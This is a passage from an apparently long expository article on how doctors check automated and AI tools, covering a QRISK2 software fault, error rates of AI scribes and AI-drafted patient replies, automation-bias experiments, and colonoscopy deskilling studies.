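GPs failed to notice the SystmOne fault both when QRISK2 was new and after it had become routine. The calculator appeared in 2008 and the fault dates from 2009, so the case doesn't fit the pattern of GPs checking what went into a calculator at first and stopping as it became familiar. Nobody seems to have measured how often they compared the calculator's fields with the record in either period.

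GPs probably also had no norm of oversight to abandon. Kearney and Gray reminded them of NICE's advice that clinical judgement should always inform how they interpret a score. A GP could follow that advice conscientiously without asking whether the software had found every diagnosis. William Beeby, another member of the GPs' committee, told Pulse that QRISK2 was "the tool we've been told to use". TPP called it an advisory tool that another company, ClinRisk, had developed. A GP could reasonably assume that one of these organisations had tested the tool's connection to the patient record.

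SystmOne's records might show whether GPs' habits changed. If they distinguish scores that a clinician typed in from scores that the software filled in, researchers could count each kind by year. A steady fall in typed scores would show that GPs were handling the inputs less. It would not prove that they were checking less, because a GP can copy a number from one screen to another without thinking.

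Typing in the data by hand also has risks. Ardens' *QRISK3 calculator*, a help page from a company that makes templates for GPs, says that Ardens decided for safety reasons not to build the newer QRISK3 into its products and sends users to the website instead. It also warns users that they may make mistakes when they look up each risk factor and enter it. A GP who mistypes a blood pressure usually gets one patient's score wrong, whereas a mistake in a translation table can affect every patient with the same code until someone finds it. Automatic filling may therefore cause fewer errors overall but make each remaining error more dangerous.

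Similar faults have occurred elsewhere in the record. IT Pro's *Errors with third-party NHS IT system led to “significant” patient risk* describes two that came to light within three days of each other. Prescriptions that staff had cancelled in SystmOne remained active in other systems, and updates to patients' records did not reach the national summary that other clinicians read. A clinician who carefully checked a patient's medicines against that summary could still have been using an out-of-date list.

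Patients can sometimes catch errors that a practice cannot see. In its *January 2026 Pathology Issues Update* (2026), the software supplier Welby Innovate told practices that a status code had kept some patients who replied to an offer of medication off the list for review. The practices had no reason to look for these patients. But the questionnaire had told patients to get in touch if they heard nothing within a couple of weeks, and the company expected that many had already done so. A patient with a wrong QRISK2 score, by contrast, was not waiting for a reply and so had no reason to call.

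## Reviewing notes and messages drafted by AI

A GP could not tell from looking at a QRISK2 score that it was wrong. If she reads an AI scribe's note before signing it, she has a better chance of catching an error, because she can compare it with what she remembers of the consultation.

### Dictated but not read

Long before AI scribes existed, doctors dictated letters, secretaries typed them, and the doctors were supposed to read them before signing. Some letters went out marked "dictated but not read" instead, so the next doctor knew the author had not checked the typing. An AI-drafted note usually has no such mark, even if the doctor approved it unread.

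Speech recognition software later took over much of the typing and made many mistakes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review article for dentists, reports that human review cut the share of notes produced this way with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewing a draft can therefore work well, although about one note in 13 still had a significant error.

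However, a second person sometimes checked dictated documents. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined documents that both the software and professional transcriptionists had worked on. Finding mistakes was part of the transcriptionists' job, and they had no patients waiting. A GP who uses an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist to check the notes.

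With dictation, the doctor still composed the note, so the typical error was a wrong word. An AI scribe turns speech into text and then chooses what belongs in the note, and it can make mistakes at either stage. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test of speech recognition in which one product changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

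AI scribes may cause more trouble when they write the note than when they transcribe the consultation. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played simulated consultations to five AI scribes. Four produced transcripts that could be assessed. These averaged 13.9 errors per consultation, but only about a fifth of those errors reached the note. The notes had many other faults, mostly missing information.

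### What AI scribes get wrong

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient. In 57, British clinicians saw actors in mock primary care appointments. Another 45 were simulated American consultations, and the team wrote the remaining 40.

An AI model searched each note 12 times and listed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled their disagreements. They upheld 618 errors. At least one of these appeared in 31.3% of the notes overall and in 43.4% of those from the mock British consultations.

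Some of the errors could have harmed a patient. A clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. One scribe wrote nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned, in place of the ibuprofen that a patient took for period pain. Another recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

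Two of the three AI scribes also recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash. An entry like this is easy to skim past because it looks the same as one in a good note.

The team works at Composo, which builds commercial tools for evaluating AI, so they benefit if buyers worry about errors. They used none of their own products in the study, and they published their prompts and the 618 errors. A doctor on the team agreed that 20 of 21 sampled errors were real, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 she saw. But the two also accepted all 13 of the possible errors they saw that the AI reviewers had rejected. Either the AI reviewers were very strict, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows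 them a possible error.

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues tested this by reviewing 115 of the notes again. Under the original instruction to dismiss any suspected error that could reasonably be argued away, 28% of these notes had at least one error. When the team told one of the same models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing, the figure rose to 97%. Many of the extra findings were minor, such as text under the wrong heading. A supplier that advertises a low error rate may simply have used a narrow definition of an error.

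The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would have supplied the names and sexes they sometimes invented. Excluding errors that involve invented identities or dates, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. The study also had no doctor-written notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite an evaluation by another scribe's supplier, in which reviewers found invented information in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes on the same consultations.

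*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from real patients. In a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. They found something missing from 18% and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3% they found an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a GP who sees 30 patients a day would get one or two such drafts daily.

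### What a draft leaves out

Suppose the gout patient tells his GP that a hospital clinic has given him clarithromycin, and the AI scribe leaves it out. Every sentence in the note may still be true, so the GP can read it carefully, find nothing wrong and sign it. The next doctor who prescribes colchicine will not know about the interaction.

The GP can notice the omission only if she remembers the remark. Software that helps her check for wrong sentences may not help her find missing ones. Abridge, an American AI scribe, lets a doctor highlight any part of the note and see the matching passage of the transcript. If the note leaves out the clarithromycin, she has nothing to highlight and would have to read the whole transcript to find it.

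AI reviewers also have trouble noticing missing information. In a companion study by Fox and colleagues, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63 at telling notes with missing information from clean ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. They did better with notes that had added or altered information, scoring between 0.79 and 0.94.

Studies differ on how common omissions are. They made up 23% of the errors that Fox and colleagues counted, but between 54% and 86% in earlier audits. Much of this gap may be due to method. The AI reviewers upheld 25% of suspected inventions but only 6% of suspected omissions, because leaving a fact out of a note is easier to justify than inventing one. The results are closer when measured as the share of notes with omissions, which was 15% in Fox's study and 18% in Taylor's.

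Taylor's 18% is probably too low. The physicians counted information as omitted if they would have included it in a note they wrote themselves. They typically rated a note about four hours after the consultation and could not report details they had forgotten by then.

Doctors do notice some omissions. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, several of whom regularly edited the drafts to add that the patient had denied certain symptoms. A doctor who has written hundreds of notes about headaches knows which symptoms a headache note should rule out, so she notices when one is missing, but she has no such list to help her notice that a draft has left out a remark only this patient would make.

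Doctors who write their own notes also leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues report that in direct comparisons AI omitted less than clinicians did, though it invented more. An AI scribe may therefore produce a more complete record even if the GP misses most of its omissions.

### How much doctors change

In the pilot at Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) untouched. The average share of words changed varied by physician, from 1.9% to 69.3%.

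The physicians left 14.9% of the drafted notes untouched, which is weak evidence of carelessness. When they rated a sample of drafts, they found no worrying errors in 68% of them, so they would have left far more notes untouched if they had edited only to correct such errors. But they had volunteered to test a new tool, and their hospital had asked them to look for its mistakes, so they were probably more careful than they would be after a year of routine use.

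The share of words changed is also a poor measure of checking. If the GP corrects "did" to "did not" in the note about ibuprofen, she adds one word to a note of perhaps 300, a change of about 0.3%, but it may be her most important edit of the day. A colleague who cuts a third of the same draft for wordiness but misses the error will appear to have reviewed it far more thoroughly.

Much editing consists of cutting. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, compared AI drafts with final notes from 34,726 consultations at Irvine. The final notes contained 28% fewer everyday health terms and 29% fewer medical ones. They then statistically sorted 207 clinicians into three groups by how they edited.

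| Editing profile | Clinicians | Sections with no change in terms |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 175 (84.5%) | 5.5% |
| High-intensity | 28 (13.5%) | 1.7% |
| Minimal | 4 (1.9%) | 100% |

Only four clinicians fell into the minimal group, which is reassuring, but the researchers had set the number of groups at three, so there may not be three natural types of editor. They also measured changes in vocabulary, so a clinician who only corrected "did" to "did not" would probably have counted as making no change.

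The content of the edits is more informative. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes from Irvine. Of these passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% involved symptoms and 27% involved medication. Changes of wording or tone were much less common. These clinicians were therefore attending to the parts of a note where an error matters most. The researchers did not check whether the drafts were wrong, and they sampled only notes with edits, so the results do not show how many errors the clinicians missed.

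Clinicians also edit for reasons that have little to do with errors. Of the 30 whom Guo and colleagues interviewed, 26 talked about making the note professional and quick to read, 25 about billing or legal requirements, and 17 about protecting the accuracy of the record. American doctors need a detailed note to justify the charge for a visit, which gives them a reason to read the draft even if they trust it. NHS GPs mostly do not bill for each consultation, so they lack this incentive, though they also fear being sued.

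No study has measured how many of an AI scribe's errors clinicians catch before they sign. The nearest evidence is a supplier's own study by Bergman and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians checking the same notes without help found them in 6.2%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians identified about a quarter of the faulty notes. It probably raised some false alarms, so the true share may be higher. But these clinicians were looking for errors, and a GP in a hurry to finish her notes may catch fewer.

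In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that pace, a GP who sees 30 patients a day would spend two and a quarter hours editing drafts.

### Whether doctors accept more as they gain experience

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) followed 1,868 physicians in an American hospital network that introduced Abridge in stages between May 2024 and November 2025. It measured the acceptance rate, the share of AI-drafted text that a physician keeps unchanged. This rate should rise if physicians gradually stop checking.

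In the study's raw data, acceptance stayed between 80% and 90% throughout. But in a regression that compared each physician's later months with their first month of access and adjusted for the calendar month, acceptance was 4 percentage points higher in months two to five and 10.8 points higher in months six to twelve. For primary care physicians, the increase in months six to twelve was 30.5 points.

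Those figures are hard to reconcile. Acceptance in primary care was already 80% to 85% immediately after physicians got access, so adding 30.5 points would take it above 100%. The regression adjusts for calendar month, so it need not match the raw data exactly, but that adjustment is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The more likely explanation is how the researchers treated months without any AI text. They do not state this directly, but they describe acceptance as jumping "from zero" when physicians got access, which suggests that they counted earlier months as 0%. The acceptance regression covers 27,639 physician-months (one physician in one month). By the paper's totals, about 25,000 of these came before the physician had access, which leaves fewer than 3,000 with a real acceptance rate. A regression on such data can show acceptance rising when physicians have only started to use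 the scribe.

The results for different groups of physicians support this suspicion. The researchers also measured how much more likely physicians became to keep an AI note at all, and the two increases are almost the same size in every group.

| Physicians | Rise in text accepted unchanged, months 6–12 | Rise in keeping AI notes, months 6–12 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.8 points | 11.5 points |
| Primary care | 30.5 points | 33.5 points |
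| Other specialties | 7.3 points | 6.7 points |
| Main hospital | 19.6 points | 18.4 points |
| Other sites | 6.4 points | 7.2 points |
| Women | 13.2 points | 13.8 points |
| Men | 8.2 points | 8.9 points |

The rise of 10.8 points is weak evidence that checking declined, because there would be no obvious reason for the two columns to match so closely if physicians had become less critical of the text.

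Aslim and colleagues take the rise at face value and offer three explanations. The first is that the scribe makes each note less work, so physicians can produce more of them. This explains why they used it more often, but not why they would accept more of each draft. The second is that physicians, who recorded more audio per note as they gained experience, may have learned to speak in a way that produces better drafts. The third is that the mix of consultations or physicians changed. The regression accounts for some differences between physicians by comparing each physician with themselves, but a physician may still have begun to use the scribe for different kinds of visit.

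These explanations do not include physicians reading less carefully, but neither the study nor the flat raw data can rule that out. Suppose a physician changes 64 words in a 400-word draft, 60 for style and four to correct errors. Her acceptance rate is 84%. If she stops correcting errors but keeps editing for style, it rises to 85%, a change too small to see on the researchers' graph.

A real rise in the acceptance rate would be just as hard to interpret, because physicians can read a draft carefully without editing it. The drafts may also have improved, since Abridge tests new versions of its software against the current one before releasing them. The rate covers only notes that physicians kept, so it leaves out drafts they disliked enough to discard.

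Physicians spent less time writing notes once they had the AI scribe, and the time continued to fall after the first three months. They used some of the time saved to see five or six more patients a month. The continued fall could be because the drafts improved, physicians became more skilled at using the scribe, or they read the drafts more quickly. Comparing signed notes with recordings could show which, but the network keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, so researchers would have to start collecting them before physicians' habits changed.

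### Replies to patients' messages

Clinicians have been much more willing to reject AI drafts of their messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises several American pilots in which software drafted replies to real patients. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one pilot and 17.5% in another, where they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. Average use was 20% in a Stanford pilot described in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024).

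Clinicians at a Dutch teaching hospital used AI drafts more often. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians. For each reply, the clinician chose to start from the AI draft or a blank page. They started from the draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those they kept less than a tenth of it. They made substantial use of the AI's text in only about a quarter of all replies.

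One patient in that study needed to send in a stool sample after having norovirus. The draft advised waiting until three weeks had passed. The clinician changed this to four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high, and expressed sympathy. The AI's advice was plausible, and a clinician who was only looking for obvious mistakes might have sent it.

Physicians also kept some parts of a draft and changed others. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) describes a reply in which the physician left the opening paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. In another example, the physician cut a reply from 103 words to 59.

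These pilots are good evidence against the idea that clinicians will sign whatever AI drafts for them. Clinicians may reject message drafts more readily than AI scribes' notes because starting again takes less work. The replies that the Dutch clinicians wrote from a blank page had a median length of 34 words and took about as long as replies that made substantial use of the draft (157 and 153 seconds). A GP who rejects her AI scribe's draft has to write the whole note from memory, so she may accept a mediocre note when she would have deleted a mediocre message.

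The low figures are also weak evidence of how well clinicians checked the drafts they did use. A clinician who rejects four out of five drafts for being too long or too cheerful can still miss a dangerous mistake in the fifth. Joshua Biro and colleagues reported in 2025 that primary care doctors in a simulation sent some erroneous drafts without editing them. Hu and colleagues summarise a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the AI's replies carried a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited.

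Most of the pilots used GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, and the clinicians had only just started using the software. As the drafts improve, clinicians will have good reason to use more of them. In the pilot where clinicians had used 17.5% of drafts, the share later doubled to 35.8%. But by then nurses had joined the physicians, so the rise may reflect who was using the software rather than a change in habits.

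### Writing as part of thinking

A GP who reviews an AI draft instead of writing the note herself may think through the case less thoroughly, even if she catches every error in the draft. When she writes up a man with a swollen toe, she has to choose a diagnosis, decide how sure she is and give her reasons. An infected joint can look like gout and needs urgent treatment. As she types "no fever", she may realise that she never took his temperature. If the draft already gives gout as the diagnosis and a sensible plan, she only has to agree with it.

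The clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed described drafts that made this kind of agreement too easy. One said that when a clinician mentions a possibility, the AI "writes it as if it's definitive". Another found that the AI recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it. A clinician in psychiatry called the drafted assessments "severely lacking", because the work depends on inferring what patients mean from what they say.

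Many of these clinicians put the doubt back, for example by adding "likely" to a diagnosis. But only 4% of the edited passages in the team's study of 200 notes involved a change in certainty. The other drafts may have expressed the right amount of doubt, or the clinicians may have read overconfident sentences and accepted them.

The thinking may also happen earlier, during the consultation. Several clinicians had started to describe their examination aloud so that the AI scribe would record it, and some ended the consultation by going through each problem and their plan for it. A GP who does this has to put her reasoning into words while the patient is still there to correct her and she can still examine him. That may be better than working it out alone in the evening. The benefit depends on her speaking plainly, though, and Guo and colleagues warn that doctors may use more jargon to get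 a better note and leave the patient confused.

In the Dutch message study, clinicians who made substantial use of an AI draft waited a median of 53 seconds before they began to edit, compared with 34 seconds before starting on a blank page. They then spent 74 seconds on the text itself, compared with 88. The draft replaced some of their writing with reading, but the timings don't measure how hard they were thinking during either.

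Nobody appears to have tested whether doctors reason less well when they edit a note than when they write one. Researchers could give GPs the same recorded consultation, ask half of them to write the note and half to correct a draft, and then ask all of them what else might be wrong with the patient. If the GPs who edited thought of fewer alternatives, editing a draft could weaken doctors' reasoning even when the draft is accurate.

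## Forming a judgement without the machine

A GP can catch an AI scribe's mistake only if she remembers what the patient said. Catching a wrong diagnosis from the software requires her to form her own and be willing to keep it when the two differ. This takes more skill than any other check. Researchers have run many experiments on it, but nearly all lasted a day or less.

### Computer-read electrocardiograms

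An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. ECG machines have printed a suggested diagnosis above the tracing for decades, but a doctor must still read the tracing herself and confirm or correct the suggestion. Doctors call this over-reading.

Checking a machine's reading of an electrocardiogram (ECG) should be one of the easier habits to keep up. The heart tracing is on the same sheet as the diagnosis, and doctors learn to read tracings as students. If the machine prints "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke, the doctor can check whether the small regular waves that disappear in that condition are missing from the tracing.

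Even so, clinicians sometimes accept wrong readings. *Black Box Warning*, an article for infectious disease specialists, cites a study of ECGs on which the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm and with anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding.

Clinicians therefore rejected about three-quarters of these errors, whereas clinicians in the scribe supplier's study identified only about a quarter of the faulty notes. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but over-reading has advantages over checking a scribe, including an explicit rule and years of training. The ECG figure comes from a single study, so it can't show whether over-reading has weakened over the decades.

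### Deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who should have been unusually alert, because all had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

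Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained planted errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

However, the trial had no group working without AI. A doctor who ignored the flawed recommendations would still have tended to score lower than one who got good advice, because she had less help. Some of the gap may therefore be due to missing help rather than automation bias.

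In a simulation study of 223 health professionals, wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were alone, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2023, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

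| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice wrong. But the researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI. Users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 12 times in 40.

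The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues abandoned correct estimates at a rate of 7%. This rate is not directly comparable with the radiologists' results, which look far worse. The 7% counts only answers that changed from right to wrong, while the radiologists' figures also include mammograms they would have misjudged anyway.

The AI also influenced pathologists who did not abandon a correct answer. Its figure had nearly as much effect on their final estimate as their own earlier one. Researchers often measure this influence as the weight of advice:

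w = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a GP puts a patient's risk of cancer at 10%, the tool gives 20% and she settles on 15%, she has moved halfway to the tool's estimate and so given it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which GPs assessing cancer risk with an AI tool gave it an average weight of about 0.54. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3. Moving halfway is sensible if the tool's estimate is about as good as the GP's and independent of hers. But if she always moves halfway, a badly wrong estimate will move her further than a slightly wrong one.

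Experience usually helps clinicians resist automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, further training cut the odds of this bias by about 90%, though such a large effect in so small a group needs confirming. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports the most encouraging result. When an AI gave a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. People with more clinical experience were better at resisting the AI's error.

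Confidence is a less reliable guide. In Rosbach's study, pathologists who had been confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Doctors who read the AI's answer first may find it hard to think of anything else. A team at Duke University tested software for finding swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans. It helped expert radiologists find them but also raised false alarms. In an essay for Time, Doraiswamy and Benioff report that the team concluded radiologists should read the scan carefully first and then use the software as a second opinion.

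Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared doctors consulting an AI before and after forming their own judgement. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted their answers into the AI and revised them after reading its response.

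| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better, a statistically significant difference. Forming a view first therefore brought no benefit in this trial, and may have done some harm.

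That is weak evidence against the Duke team's advice. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI scored higher than the doctors did without it, so doctors who followed it closely were bound to do well. A doctor's own view is most useful when the AI is wrong, and the trial was not designed to examine those cases separately. It did show that a second opinion can hurt. After reading the second opinion, doctors improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

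The doctor's own answers also influenced the AI's second opinion. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's suggestions with doctors' initial answers in 58 cases. The suggestions included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI had not received the doctor's answers, and in 48% when the doctor had pasted them in, although it had been instructed to analyse the case before considering them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same problem.

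If a GP types "I think this is gout" into an AI answer tool, a reply that confirms gout is weak evidence that she is right. She would learn more by deciding on a diagnosis first, leaving it out of her question and then comparing it with the tool's answer.

Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion takes time. Among doctors who followed the trial's instructions, those who answered first took 92 seconds longer per case, which is a lot in a nine-minute consultation. Some software may leave no time for this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a system that suggested diagnoses while physicians were still questioning the patient, and found signs of overreliance.

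### Whether doctors lose the skill

A doctor can keep her own view only if she can still form one. Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool. The best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

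*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the roughly three months before and after they introduced AI software at the end of 2021. Once the software arrived, the centres switched it on or off according to the date, as part of a trial. The share of non-AI colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

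The later group of patients was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but included more men, who have more adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

It is harder to rule out that doctors found fewer adenomas because they were busier. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, a figure that includes those done with AI but leaves out the first 100 at each centre. The study also had no comparison centres without AI, which could have shown whether detection would have fallen that winter anyway.

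Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for people with decades of experience to lose an ability. They may have searched less actively because they were used to the software pointing things out. Another team had found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when they used AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, suggest that doctors shift their effort to other parts of the examination, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. They think this is safe only if hospitals also preserve doctors' ability to work without AI.

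The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). Because these are rare, the study could have missed a real difference. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote in their reply to letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

A later trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

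| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After its removal, their detection rate was not significantly different from their starting rate, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed overall, although three of them got worse and three got better.

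The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also can't exclude a modest decline, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%.

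Other evidence is also reassuring but limited. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may have improved for other reasons. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

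Hospitals can track detection rates in colonoscopy, but general practice has no equivalent measure of how well GPs diagnose patients, so a similar decline there could go unnoticed.

### Why a single session cannot show fading

A one-afternoon experiment can show that doctors follow wrong advice, but not whether they follow it more readily after a year. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that helps people make decisions, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 trials (19%) dealt with how users' behaviour might change with repeated use.

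Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that researchers often mix together. Suppose doctors who have never used an AI tool diagnose 75% of cases correctly. Doctors using it for the first time get 85% right, those who have used it for a year get 80%, and those who lose access after a year get 70%.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in this invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use, compared with never using it | +10 points |
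| Habituation | A year of use, compared with first use | −5 points |
| Global | A year of use, compared with never using it | +5 points |
| Skilling | Losing access after a year, compared with never using it | −5 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A single-session trial would show a gain of about ten points. A year-long trial that compared only users with non-users would show a gain of five, and researchers might call the tool a success without seeing that half the initial benefit had gone. If doctors' checking fades, the decline should appear in the habituation effect, while deskilling should appear in the skilling effect.

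Researchers need to take all four measurements at the same time, because patients and working conditions change over a year. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose assigning doctors at random to use the tool throughout, never use it, start on different dates or stop on different dates. In any month, the researchers can compare new users with long-term users, and doctors who have just stopped with doctors who never started.

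Many trials instead switch the software on for some of a doctor's patients and off for others. This can mislead, because using the software for one patient may change how the doctor treats the next. The Polish centres similarly switched it on and off by date. Budzyń and his co-authors noted in their reply that if AI made those doctors less watchful on the days without it, comparing the two kinds of day would exaggerate its benefit.

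Wang and Baiocchi also assume the software stays the same throughout, which is unrealistic for many AI scribes and answer tools. Researchers could keep one version for testing and give doctors new simulated cases every few months, some with planted errors. They would need to record each doctor's view before showing the AI's, and count both the wrong advice the doctor followed and the good advice the doctor rejected. Doctors might get better with practice at telling the two apart. The study would also need many doctors, since 13 or 19 people are too few to reveal a small change in habits.

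Until someone runs such a study, the direct evidence of fading is mostly clinicians' own reports. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 people who work in cancer care and an AI developer. Concerns about overreliance and less critical review of AI results came up, but the interviews do not show how common the problem is.

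### When overriding the AI does harm

When a doctor disagrees with the AI, keeping to her own view protects the patient only if she is more likely to be right, and on difficult diagnoses she now often isn't.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in Science that October, in which the company's AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

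Suppose a physician and the AI each diagnose 100 of the very hard cases with those success rates, and that their errors are unrelated. If she overrode the AI every time they disagreed, she would correct about six wrong diagnoses and replace about 53 right ones with wrong ones. In practice, some cases are hard for both, so she would probably correct even fewer.

Doctors sometimes reject good advice from AI tools. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians written cases to diagnose with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some of the physicians who had GPT-4 may have asked it poor questions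 rather than rejected good answers. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and got better results with a version of GPT-4 they had designed to work with doctors.

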